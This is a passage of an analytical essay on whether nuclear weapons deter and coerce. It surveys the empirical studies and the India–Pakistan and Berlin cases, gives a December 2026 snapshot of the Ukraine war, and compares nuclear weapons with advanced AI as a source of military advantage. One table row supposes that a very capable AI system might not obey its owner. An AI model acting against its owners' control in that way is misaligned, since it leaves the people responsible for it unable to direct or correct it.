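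Western leaders have been more cautious about Russia's warnings against direct intervention. For years they have sent Ukraine equipment that Russia warned them not to send, but they discuss sending troops mainly as a guarantee after a ceasefire. This suggests that they judged each warning by what Russia would have at stake, since a war with NATO would threaten Russia's survival and a shipment of fighter jets would not.

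### The war in December 2026

Russia holds about 20 percent of Ukraine, according to Soha's *Nga - Ukraine* (2026), a Vietnamese article that cites Reuters. Ukraine is striking Russia's oil industry, and Russia is bombing Ukraine's energy system as winter begins.

American envoys brought Russian and Ukrainian negotiators together in Abu Dhabi on November 10 and 11, after an eight-month pause that Glavred's *Трамп поспішає укласти мир до січня, Путін вимагає Донбас* attributes to the war with Iran. Russia wants the whole of the Donbas (the Donetsk and Luhansk regions in eastern Ukraine) and the return of NATO's forces to their 1997 positions, before the alliance expanded eastwards. Ukraine has sought to freeze the war along the front line. Meduza's *Ukrainian negotiator says peace talks with Russia could produce a deal* (2026) reports that one of Ukraine's negotiators said after the talks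 that the two sides could reach a deal before the New Year.

By December 4 the sides had set no date for another round of talks. Ukraine, its European allies and the American envoys met that day to align their positions, and Britain and France accused Russia of stalling, according to Fenbert's *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (2026).

Two weeks earlier, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had jointly reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one. Their declaration did not mention Ukraine, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired in February, and the three leaders announced no new arms-control commitments.

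If Ukraine gives up more of Donetsk, the case will be as hard to classify as Suez. The Russian army, the bombing of power stations and American pressure for a quick deal would all be more obvious causes than Putin's nuclear threats.

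## What nuclear weapons deter

Russia's nuclear arsenal is probably one reason no NATO country has sent troops to fight in Ukraine. Even skeptics accept that nuclear weapons deter in this way, but their agreement rests more on theory than on data, because deterrence is hard to measure.

Nuclear weapons might deter in several ways, and each needs its own evidence. They might protect their owner from attack, which *Deterrence* (Lebow and Stein 1990) calls direct deterrence. They might protect the owner's allies, which is extended deterrence. And they might protect the owner when it makes conventional military moves, by making opponents afraid to hit back hard.

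### Counting wars that did not happen

To count a deterrent success, a researcher has to show that a government wanted to attack and that a threat changed its mind.

Lebow and Stein thought Huth and Russett's list of deterrent threats did not deal adequately with the problem of unclear intentions. For example, they cited historians who described Soviet pressure on Turkey in 1946 as purely diplomatic. If those historians are right, there was no Soviet attack for the United States to deter. Intentions can be unclear even when a leader announces them. President Sukarno of Indonesia threatened to take western New Guinea from the Netherlands by force, but his chief of staff warned that the army could not invade before the middle of 1962. The two governments settled the dispute before Indonesian officers thought an invasion could succeed.

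Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. Huth and Russett code the Berlin blockade of 1948 as a success for American deterrence, while Alexander George and Richard Smoke, in an early study of deterrence, code it as a failure. Both are defensible, since the Soviet Union cut the land routes to West Berlin but did not seize it.

These disputes weaken the usual evidence that deterrence works better than compellence. Huth and Russett's count gives deterrent threats a success rate of 59 percent, compared with 41 percent for compellent threats in Sechser's article and 30 percent in his book with Fuhrmann. But Lebow and Stein's stricter count puts the success rate for deterrence at 20 percent at most. They also list eight cases in the deterrence data that were actually compellence, because the defender was trying to undo something the challenger had already done. Five of the eight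 succeeded. These numbers are too small to show that compellence is easier, but the success rates do not establish that it is harder either. Schelling's reasons for thinking compellence harder are still better evidence than the counts.

Lists of deterrent threats also leave out what may be the most important cases, those in which an adversary never seriously considered attacking. Lebow and Stein call this general deterrence, which rests on the balance of power, and distinguish it from immediate deterrence, a threat meant to stop a specific challenge. A list of crises contains only cases of immediate deterrence, so general deterrence had already partly failed in every case on it.

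### Do nuclear-armed states fight fewer wars?

Researchers can compare how often different pairs of states fight without having to establish what each government intended. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, did this for all pairs of states. He found that disputes and wars were more likely when only one state had nuclear weapons, and that the odds of war were much lower when both did.

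Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, report that the earlier estimate implied pairs of nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars, which is implausible. Bell and Miller (2013) attribute the overestimate to a computational error.

The historical record is too thin to support a precise estimate of how much nuclear weapons reduce the chance of war. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith 2021) counts 44 pairs of nuclear-armed states between 1954 and 2010, observed for a combined 1,115 years. Suppose, hypothetically, that without nuclear weapons these pairs would have fought one war in every hundred of those years, or about eleven wars in total. If the only war they fought was the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan, then nuclear weapons made war about eleven times less likely. But because this estimate rests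 on a single war, the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

Using methods they consider more appropriate, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs, nor significantly more or less likely to clash short of war. They point out that nuclear states have other reasons not to fight each other, because most are far apart and a conventional war between great powers would be very destructive anyway. But a study of so few wars could easily miss a real effect, and Bell and Miller acknowledge that nuclear weapons may deter certain wars, such as wars of conquest.

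They also found more low-level conflict, though not more war, between nuclear and non-nuclear states. They attribute this to states expanding their interests after getting the bomb and starting to quarrel with countries they had not fought before. Suh (2022), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, found that this result depends heavily on including every pair of states and pooling them in a single model.

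Including every pair of states in a model is a problem because most pairs have nothing to fight about. Bailo and Goldsmith note that such a model gives Botswana and Costa Rica the same weight as India and Pakistan. Their own figures use an index that combines how far a dispute escalated with how many soldiers died.

| Nuclear states in the pair | Pairs | Years of observation | Average conflict level |
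|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

States with serious enemies are more likely to build nuclear weapons, so these averages do not show that the weapons cause conflict. By a rough calculation from the published averages, India and Pakistan account for more than a quarter of the conflict between nuclear states, and the five most hostile pairs account for about 85 percent. Another 25 pairs had none, so hardly any pair is near the average.

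### Does it matter how a state plans to use its weapons?

These studies treat all nuclear states alike. The political scientist Vipin Narang argues that a state's plans for its weapons matter more than merely having them. He studied six smaller nuclear powers and sorted them into three postures:

- **Catalytic:** the state uses its weapons to make a powerful patron, usually the United States, step in to protect it. Narang puts South Africa here, along with Israel until about 1991 and Pakistan until 1998.
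- **Assured retaliation:** the state promises to answer a nuclear attack. This is the posture of China, India and, since 1991, Israel.
- **Asymmetric escalation:** the state threatens to use nuclear weapons first if it suffers a conventional attack. France and present-day Pakistan have this posture.

In *What Does it Take to Deter?* (2013), Narang finds that only an asymmetric escalation posture deters other states from starting and escalating conflicts, and that even assured retaliation fails to deter intense conventional attacks. If he is right, a state cannot count on secure nuclear weapons alone to prevent a conventional war.

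*H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17* (McAllister, Coe and colleagues, 2015) covers the main objections to Narang's later book. Andrew Coe called the statistics the book's weakest part, because having a dangerous neighbour affects both the posture a state chooses and how often other states attack it. Narang replied that threatened states are the most likely to choose asymmetric escalation, so this bias should make that posture look less effective than it is.

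This is a good answer for Pakistan but a weak one for France. During the Cold War, France lay behind NATO's front line in Germany, and it has had no hostile neighbour since. Its quiet record may therefore have little to do with its nuclear plans. With only two countries in the category, the effect of the posture is hard to separate from their circumstances.

Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, thought Narang judged the catalytic posture by the wrong standard, because its purpose is to bring in a patron and Israel got American weapons during the 1973 war. Alexandre Debs warned that a posture that deters by making early nuclear use more likely also makes any war that breaks out more dangerous. Narang agreed and said most states should not adopt asymmetric escalation.

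### Attacks on nuclear-armed states

Several states have attacked a nuclear-armed state despite its arsenal.

| Year | State attacked | Attacker | What the attacker did | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Israel | Egypt and Syria | Invaded land that Israel had occupied since 1967 | Conventional counter-offensive |
| 1982 | Britain | Argentina | Seized the Falkland Islands | Britain retook the islands with conventional forces |
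| 1999 | India | Pakistan | Occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of Kashmir | India recaptured key posts; Pakistan withdrew |
| 2024–26 | Israel | Iran | Fired missiles and drones at Israel | Conventional strikes on Iran |
| 2025 | Pakistan | India | Bombed alleged militant sites, then air bases | Drones and missiles, then a ceasefire |

None of these attackers tried to conquer the nuclear state or overthrow its government. This fits Avey's argument that states can fight a nuclear power fairly safely if they do not threaten anything vital. But often they would not have tried even if their opponent had no nuclear weapons, since Argentina could not have invaded Britain, and Iran has no border with Israel.

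Egypt and Syria are a better test because they had large armies next to Israel. Egypt planned to cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land on the other side, not to march on Tel Aviv. Israel's nuclear weapons may have been one reason for this modest aim. Another was its air force, which could have destroyed Egyptian troops who advanced beyond the range of their own anti-aircraft missiles.

Iran's attacks on Israel show that nuclear weapons do not reliably deter retaliation. In April 2024 Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel after an Israeli strike on an Iranian consular building in Damascus. Israel and its partners shot most of them down. After Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, Iranian missiles killed about thirty people in Israel. A state under attack may feel it has to respond, whatever weapons the attacker has.

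India's military actions since 2016 provide a later test of Narang's finding. He considered Pakistan's posture a success partly because India did not attack Pakistan in 2001–02 or after the terrorist attack on Mumbai in 2008. But India sent soldiers across the Kashmir ceasefire line in 2016 and bombed a target in undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck targets in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, and hit several air bases three days later.

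*Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a paper on India's approach, describes this rising intensity but credits nuclear deterrence with helping to prevent a full-scale war since 1998. Pakistan's threat to use nuclear weapons first has evidently not deterred Indian air strikes. It may still deter an invasion. India sent no ground troops into Pakistan in 2025, though it also had little reason to want a long war.

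### The stability-instability paradox

The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that nuclear weapons could make smaller wars more likely. If two states both have a second-strike capability and know it, they may worry less that a conventional war will become nuclear, and so be more willing to start one. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox.

In the border valley example, suppose that A seizes a ridge worth 10 units to B, and that B could retake it by counter-attacking, at a loss of 5. With no nuclear risk, B gains 5 by attacking. But if the counter-attack has more than a half-percent chance of starting a nuclear war that would do B 1,000 units of damage, B does better to let A keep the ridge.

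Which state benefits therefore depends on how stable the nuclear balance is. If there is no risk of escalation, the state with the stronger army can use it freely, as Snyder feared, but a small risk lets a weaker state seize something minor and rely on its opponent's caution. Bailo and Goldsmith quote Robert Powell's account of India and Pakistan, in which the danger of escalation keeps India from using its larger army and so lets Pakistan carry out small attacks. The best-known modern example of the paradox seems to depend on instability, the opposite of Snyder's condition.

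Other models leave the question open. In Trager's model, in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2024), conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, which supports Snyder. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* finds that a state may need larger conventional forces once it takes the risk of nuclear escalation into account, so nuclear weapons do not necessarily let a government spend less on its army.

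Bailo and Goldsmith looked for the paradox in three rivalries. To estimate how India and Pakistan would have behaved without nuclear weapons, they combined other pairs of states, weighted so that the mixture's conflict history closely resembled that of India and Pakistan before 1990, the year to which they date Pakistan's arsenal. They then compared India and Pakistan with this mixture after 1990, and did the same for China and India from 1988 and for North Korea and the United States from 2006.

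Only India and Pakistan had more conflict than their artificial counterpart. Comparing them with this counterpart is fairer than comparing them with every pair of states, but it assumes that nothing else affected conflict between them at the same time. An insurgency in Indian-administered Kashmir began shortly before 1990, and it could have increased the fighting whether or not Pakistan had the bomb.

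It is also unclear whether nuclear weapons caused India's restraint in the Kargil War, when it fought only on its own side of the ceasefire line. The political scientist Paul Kapur relies on the Indian army chief, V. P. Malik, who said that the government had wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly infers that India feared Pakistan's nuclear weapons, because a government facing an angry public and an election would not have held back just for world opinion. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence is not enough to show which of them is right. Malik's own account seems better evidence than an inference from what politicians ought to have wanted, though he might have preferred not to say that Pakistan had deterred him.

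Nuclear states that are afraid to fight each other directly may arm others to fight instead. In *Escaping Paralysis* (2024), Even Hellan Larsen argues that nuclear states often hesitate to fight nuclear rivals even at low levels. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026), Atwell and Logan find that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict, and argue that earlier studies got mixed results because they overlooked it.

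### Conventional force as a threat between nuclear states

If nuclear weapons provide cover, a state should be able to win a small battle and then use its arsenal to discourage the loser from escalating. Tyler Bowen of the US Naval War College tests this idea in *Threading the Needle*. He argues that such coercion works only if the challenger can win while keeping the fighting limited in area, targets, scale and time, and its nuclear forces would survive an attack. The loser then must choose between conceding and taking a step that might end in nuclear war.

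Bowen identifies thirteen threats of this kind in crises between nuclear states. Five worked, and he finds that both conditions held in all five. Two of the others come from the war in Ukraine, whose outcome was still undecided. Without those two, five of eleven worked.

He tests the argument by comparing two crises between India and Pakistan. In early 1999 Pakistani troops occupied empty mountain posts up to 12 kilometres inside Indian-administered territory near Kargil. India attacked the posts with infantry and then aircraft but did not let either cross the ceasefire line. By July 4 it had recaptured two of the most important heights. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington and agreed to withdraw the remaining troops.

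When India mobilised in 2001–02 to make Pakistan act against terrorists, it lacked suitable helicopters for night raids on militant camps. Capturing even small areas of Pakistan itself would have taken at least four to six weeks of fighting against prepared defences. Pakistani officers did not think India could defeat them quickly, so they saw little reason to give in.

The nuclear balance was much the same in both crises, so it does not explain why India succeeded in one and failed in the other. Bowen's explanation is convincing, but the two demands also differed. A withdrawal from a mountain is easier to define and verify than an end to support for militants, which Pakistan could promise and easily go back on. India also achieved much of its success at Kargil by brute force, retaking key posts before Pakistan agreed to leave.

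The perfect fit between Bowen's theory and his cases is weaker evidence than it appears, because it is easier to judge whether a state had a good limited option once the outcome is known. For example, he says the United States had a "somewhat limited" option in the Cuban missile crisis, although it involved bombing nuclear missile sites and invading the island. He is probably right that conventional success between nuclear states takes skill and luck, and Pakistan's failure at Kargil shows that having nuclear weapons does not guarantee that a state can keep territory it seizes.

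### Protecting allies

West Berlin is a good test of extended deterrence because the United States could not have defended it with conventional forces. An American policy document written before the 1958 crisis said that if Soviet troops blocked American units from reaching the city, the United States would send no more units and would have to resort to general war.

Khrushchev did not believe this at first. In April 1961 he told the columnist Walter Lippmann that no Western statesman was stupid enough to start a war over Berlin that would kill hundreds of millions. In July, Kennedy publicly promised to defend the city. On August 3 Khrushchev told his allies that war was possible and that the Americans might start it. He then dropped his ultimatum and built the Berlin Wall to stop East Germans from leaving.

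This is unusually good evidence, because the opponent's own words show that he changed his mind. Bowen thinks the American threat was believable because the Soviet Union, which had only four launch sites for intercontinental missiles in 1961, could not yet do much damage to the United States. If so, nuclear protection of allies should weaken as the rival's arsenal grows. Abraham Denmark and Caitlin Talmadge, whom he cites, similarly argue that a larger Chinese arsenal makes American nuclear threats over Taiwan harder to believe.

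The later history of Berlin counts against a strong version of this argument. The Soviet Union later built thousands of warheads that could reach the United States, yet it never took West Berlin. Perhaps the American promise to defend the city stayed credible enough, or perhaps the wall had solved Khrushchev's most urgent problem, the flight of East Germans to the West.

Extended deterrence can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Lebow and Stein point out that the Soviet Union sent missiles to Cuba partly to protect its ally from an expected American invasion. Instead, the missiles brought the United States close to invading.

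Nuclear weapons are only part of what makes a promise to an ally believable. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* (2001), a study of attempts to protect third parties between 1895 and 1985, found that alliances predicted behaviour more reliably than earlier work had assumed. The balance of power was strongly associated with compromise but not with outright success or failure. Much of the period came before nuclear weapons, so the study is evidence about promises of protection in general.

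### Was there a nuclear revolution?

The Berlin case raises the question of whether a state can ever be sure that its nuclear forces would survive an attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in the 1980s that they would, and that this had transformed international politics. *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution!* (d'Ambruoso, 2021) summarises his theory as holding that no one can win a nuclear war, so crises will be rare, arms races will waste money, and rivals need not constantly fear each other's military preparations. Suh adds that the theory predicts no political benefit from a larger arsenal, since it does not let a state escape destruction.

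Keir Lieber, Daryl Press and Brendan Green reject this view. They argue that nuclear states have constantly tried to offset their rivals' advantages and make their rivals' forces more vulnerable, and that more accurate missiles and better sensors make this more feasible. If a state might lose most of its weapons in a first strike, a nuclear balance that favours its opponent could reduce the damage the opponent expects to suffer, as Kroenig also supposes.

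The table shows where vulnerability would matter most. It gives the chance that at least one warhead survives an attack, assuming the attacker has a fixed chance of destroying each warhead, independently of the others.

| Warheads under attack | 90% chance of destroying each | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 92% | 39% |
| 300 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 95% |

Even an attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each warhead would almost certainly face some retaliation from a country with 300 of them, but a first strike might succeed completely against a country with ten. The defender's odds would be worse if one failure, such as lost communications, disabled many weapons at once, and better if the attacker did not know where the weapons were, as with submarines at sea.

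Jervis's theory is therefore most convincing for Russia and the United States, and least convincing for a state with a small arsenal, such as North Korea. Bowen similarly treats second-strike capability as a matter of degree. Governments have spent heavily on the ability to attack each other's nuclear forces. This contradicts the prediction that they would stop seeking such an advantage, but it does not refute Jervis's theory, because he thought leaders who sought one misunderstood their situation.

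A first strike would also have to reduce retaliation to a level a leader would accept. A 40 percent chance of losing a city is a large risk to take over a border dispute, even for a state that could destroy its opponent. Suh's finding that nuclear-armed states are no less likely to start crises with better-armed opponents suggests that weaker nuclear states count on this restraint. But a government that fears losing its few weapons may scatter them and let junior officers fire them, which makes a launch by mistake more likely.

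## Comparing AI with nuclear weapons as a source of advantage

A state with a few hundred well-hidden warheads can expect some of them to survive an attack, at least with present technology. Some people who follow AI think this will change. They expect researchers to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual tasks, and then superintelligence, which would far exceed them at nearly all. The first state to control such systems might gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest 2026) defines this as the ability to get the outcomes it prefers across every kind of power and to keep that position indefinitely, and considers it far from clear that anyone could do this. The United States did not come close to such an advantage when it had the world's only atomic bombs.

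### Who expects a decisive advantage

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. The doctrine is that AI systems will take over AI research, so even a small lead will keep growing. The leader would then use its systems to design and produce weapons until it could disable its rivals' defences at little risk to itself. The people quoted in the paper include Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who hopes that democracies can turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

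Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the boldest claims about AI's military advantage in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*, he expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He writes that perhaps only nuclear weapons have given a comparable military advantage. His prediction goes further than that comparison, because he predicts complete dominance over states without superintelligence, which nuclear states have never had over states without the bomb.

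His main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991, in which he says the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI progress became very fast.

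The Gulf War is good evidence that better technology can win battles, but not that a technological lead makes other states obey, since Iraq did not give in to the threat that came before the war. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would be decisive even against a nuclear-armed rival. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage nuclear forces, and automated factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

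*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) separates two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence, for example by using a cyberweapon to suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance. The paper's possible routes to a monopoly include sensors that reveal submarines, near-perfect missile defence, and a "fog of war machine" that confuses an enemy with elaborate deceptions.

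They argue that rivals would try to prevent this by sabotaging any AI project that seemed close to a monopoly, through cyberattacks or even by bombing data centres, and that fear of sabotage could deter every state from seeking one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that this dynamic would delay AI development by at least six months. He multiplies three estimates: 70 percent that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, 60 percent that it then attacks, and 60 percent that the United States backs down. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that the argument depends on several separate judgments.

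### Replies from the nuclear record

In one online exchange about an American "AI Manhattan Project", a participant doubted that the bomb had given the United States an extreme advantage. The participant noted that the country was already the dominant industrial power after 1945, that nuclear weapons did not decide its later wars, and that regional powers without them kept challenging it. The participant also cited Sechser's data as showing that nuclear states are generally less able to make successful compellent threats.

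Another participant replied that nobody had seriously considered invading the United States since 1945. On this view, nuclear weapons are mainly defensive because using one has such terrible consequences, whereas superintelligence would probably produce many technologies, some much subtler than a bomb. The first participant's reading is too strong, because the data support only the conclusion that nuclear states do no better. The second participant's point matters more for AI, because the nuclear record is a guide to AI only as far as AI shares the features that made the bomb hard to use.

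James Fearon argues that AI will not end the protection nuclear weapons give their owners, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and the think tank RAND. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, a state like that would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. Now its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has had no noticeable success in coercing it to stop building weapons. If an economic lead that large does not help, Fearon sees little reason why a larger one built on AI would.

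Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment make the same point in an analysis that the Bulgarian news site Fakti summarises. They note that the American economy is nearly 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington still struggles to make either country do what it wants. They think those countries' nuclear arsenals are a large part of the reason.

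Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. AI would help a state on the battlefield but would not necessarily make its government more willing to risk its cities.

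This is a strong argument about conquering nuclear states, but most states have no nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that a country with a large AI lead could win proxy wars even if deterrence held. If China had the lead, the United States could still defend its own territory but could hardly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The paper concludes that the country that fell behind would lose the power to police the globe but could still defend itself. That would be a very large change for a small state that relies on American protection.

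Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would settle everyday disputes, because nuclear powers have often struggled against non-nuclear opponents. He adds that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of military capacity. But Aschenbrenner expects robotic police and AI surveillance to let a dictator control a population almost completely. If he is right, occupying a country might take far fewer soldiers and far less patience than it did in Iraq, and Weisiger's examples would be a weaker guide.

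### What disarming a nuclear rival would take

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only under three conditions. It would have to produce a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with projects of their own. It would also have to undermine a nuclear rival's ability to retaliate. Finally, that rival would have to fail to stop the project in time, although anyone who could see the leap coming would have strong reason to try.

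Katzke and Futerman argue that the more convincing the case that superintelligence would be decisive, the more reason for China or Russia to attack a project to build it before it succeeded. The racing state would be safe only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, could not detect the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. The argument does not rule out a decisive advantage, and Katzke and Futerman do not claim that it does, but it implies that anyone who believes in such an advantage should also expect a dangerous race.

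*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a disarming strike would be worth trying. Suppose the attacker wins a prize worth V if the strike succeeds, which has probability p. If it fails, retaliation does damage D, and the attempt costs I either way. The attacker breaks even when

V = (I + (1 − p) × D) / p

If an attacker would lose 1,000 units to retaliation and 10 in making the attempt, a strike with a 50 percent chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 1,020. At 90 percent the prize must be worth more than 122. At 99 percent it must be worth more than about 20, which is still twice what the border valley in the earlier examples was worth to A. On the same assumptions as the earlier table of surviving warheads, a 90 percent chance of destroying all 300 warheads would require a better than 99.96 percent chance of destroying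 each one.

The same paper treats a race to AGI as different because it assumes that the winner would dominate the loser completely and that the loser could not strike back. Under those assumptions, waiting makes nobody safer and fear of retaliation restrains nobody. But a loser whose warheads survive can strike back, so the model assumes an answer to the main question in dispute, which is whether the winner could prevent retaliation.

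Fearon doubts that AI could meet the requirements of a disarming strike. Thousands of pieces of hardware and software would have to work together the first time, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, deploy more decoys, and choose movements at random, which no amount of intelligence could predict. If the attacker had near-perfect missile defence, the defender could smuggle small warheads into the attacker's country or hide them on the seabed. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defence.

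Aschenbrenner cites the 2024 Iranian attack on Israel to support his hopes for missile defence. The defenders reportedly shot down 99 percent of some 300 missiles. That is an excellent result against conventional warheads, but at the same interception rate, about three warheads would have exploded if all 300 missiles had been nuclear.

Fearon admits that he has no answer if AI could control the minds of a country's officers or leaders, and says that useful discussion of policy becomes hard if there is no limit on what AI might do. That is reasonable, but a limit worked out in advance is less certain than one that has been observed.

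AI could also make nuclear war more likely without giving anyone an advantage. Goldstein and Salib expect threatened states to let more people order a launch, or to set up systems that launch automatically. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and that governments have not yet developed procedures comparable to those the superpowers built over decades to manage nuclear risk. Automation might also make threats more believable, as Schwartz and Horowitz found with the British public. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of how AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises, calls that finding troubling for crisis stability. If automation does make threats more believable, AI might first contribute to coercion by strengthening nuclear threats.

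Governments' beliefs about AI may matter as much as its actual capabilities. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, argues that a government might attack a rival's AI project because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike was unrealistic.

### Where AI might give more than the bomb did

The table sets the features that shaped nuclear coercion beside the same features of AI.

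| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing or only punishing | Destroy, but cannot take or hold anything | Could do both, through drones, robots and hacking |
| Burden of use | Severe political backlash expected | Light for most uses so far |
| Taboo | Strong norm, though scholars dispute how strong | None against AI in general |
| Breadth of use | Almost only deterrence and threats | Industry, science, policing and ordinary war |
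| Secrecy | An owner can reveal its arsenal and keep its effect | Revealing a method may let the target block it |
| Spread to rivals | Soviet test four years after Hiroshima | Possibly faster, unless the leader's own AI widens the gap |
| Control | The owner decides whether to fire | A very capable system might not obey its owner |

The first reason Sechser and Fuhrmann give for the poor record of nuclear threats is that nuclear weapons can't seize anything. This limit would largely not apply to AI. Suppose country A threatens to attack country B to take a valley worth 10 to A. If A's army has a 40 percent chance of success and its losses in the war would equal 5, A would expect to lose 1 by attacking (0.4 × 10 − 5), so B can ignore the threat. If AI raised the chance to 80 percent and cut A's losses to 2, A would expect to gain 6, and B should believe the threat.

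There is some evidence that new technology can have this effect. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan, an early adopter, conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. But he expects AI to favour defenders once both sides have it, because attackers must cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire. Weisiger points to Ukraine, where each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and even simple netting. A lead in military AI might therefore be most useful against a poorly prepared opponent, and for a limited time.

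A state's threats may fail even when its army can plainly take what it wants. Sechser argues that the targets of powerful challengers fear that one concession will bring further demands. AI could make this problem worse. Patell and Guest discuss how the United States might promise not to use a decisive advantage to destroy its rivals, and they see two obstacles. The gains from breaking the promise might be so large that any penalty agreed beforehand would look trivial, and the country's leaders, or their aims, might change by the time it had the advantage. A state that was much stronger but not all-powerful would face the same doubts about smaller promises.

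The problem would disappear only if the leader were strong enough to disarm its rivals and take what it wanted without anyone's consent, which is brute force in Schelling's sense. Sechser's threat data are therefore good evidence about what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance, but weak evidence about a strategic monopoly, because no state in the data could have done to a nuclear rival what Aschenbrenner describes.

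A state that uses AI also seems likely to face much milder consequences. Launching a nuclear weapon could be expected to bring sanctions and new enemies, while armed forces already use AI to analyse intelligence without facing either. Threats to use AI should therefore be easier to believe. However, Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would almost certainly let a state get its way, from an overwhelming one, which would let it do so with negligible harm to itself. A country that could defeat China but expected to lose a city in the process would have only a decisive advantage, and might well decide not to use it.

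There is no taboo against military AI in general. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, which drew on interviews and a workshop, found that using AI does not by itself raise or lower the threshold for nuclear use, which depends on the target, the physical damage and the number of casualties. On this evidence, a government that threatened to shut down another country's hospitals would face the same outrage whether people or software did the hacking. Existing bans would still apply to biological or chemical weapons that AI had helped to design.

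The largest difference is that AI has a much wider range of uses than nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. It notes that critics of the comparison often object that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy. One proposal it describes, "Chips for Peace", would share the benefits of AI with participating states and restrict other states' supply of essential inputs. A government could hardly trade on its nuclear weapons in this way. A state that other countries depended on for AI might gain what the first section called general influence, without threatening anyone. Claims about such influence would be as hard to test as Kissinger's claim about the Soviet stockpile.

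AI's breadth also slows its military effects. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, compares AGI with electricity and the first digital computers, which had military effects only once people had built them into equipment and infrastructure. Fearon adds that even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. The atomic bomb took an enormous project to build, but a single bomber could then deliver it.

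### Where AI might give less

A country can frighten others with a nuclear arsenal they know about, because knowing that a missile exists does not help anyone stop it. Many of the capabilities people hope to get from AI would be harder to use as threats, because revealing them would help the target defend itself. If A proves that it can switch off B's power stations, B learns where to look for the weakness, but if A keeps quiet, B has no reason to be afraid. Dumbacher points out that bystanders cannot see information technology in use, and Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the Perry World House collection, add that military and civilian AI systems often work in the same way. This would make it hard for one government to judge another's strength, and so to know when to give in.

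Secrecy would help a state that planned to attack without warning. It might also help a coercer that revealed a weapon the target had not allowed for when it entered the dispute, as in Downes and Glaser's surprise path. That advantage would last only until the target found a defence.

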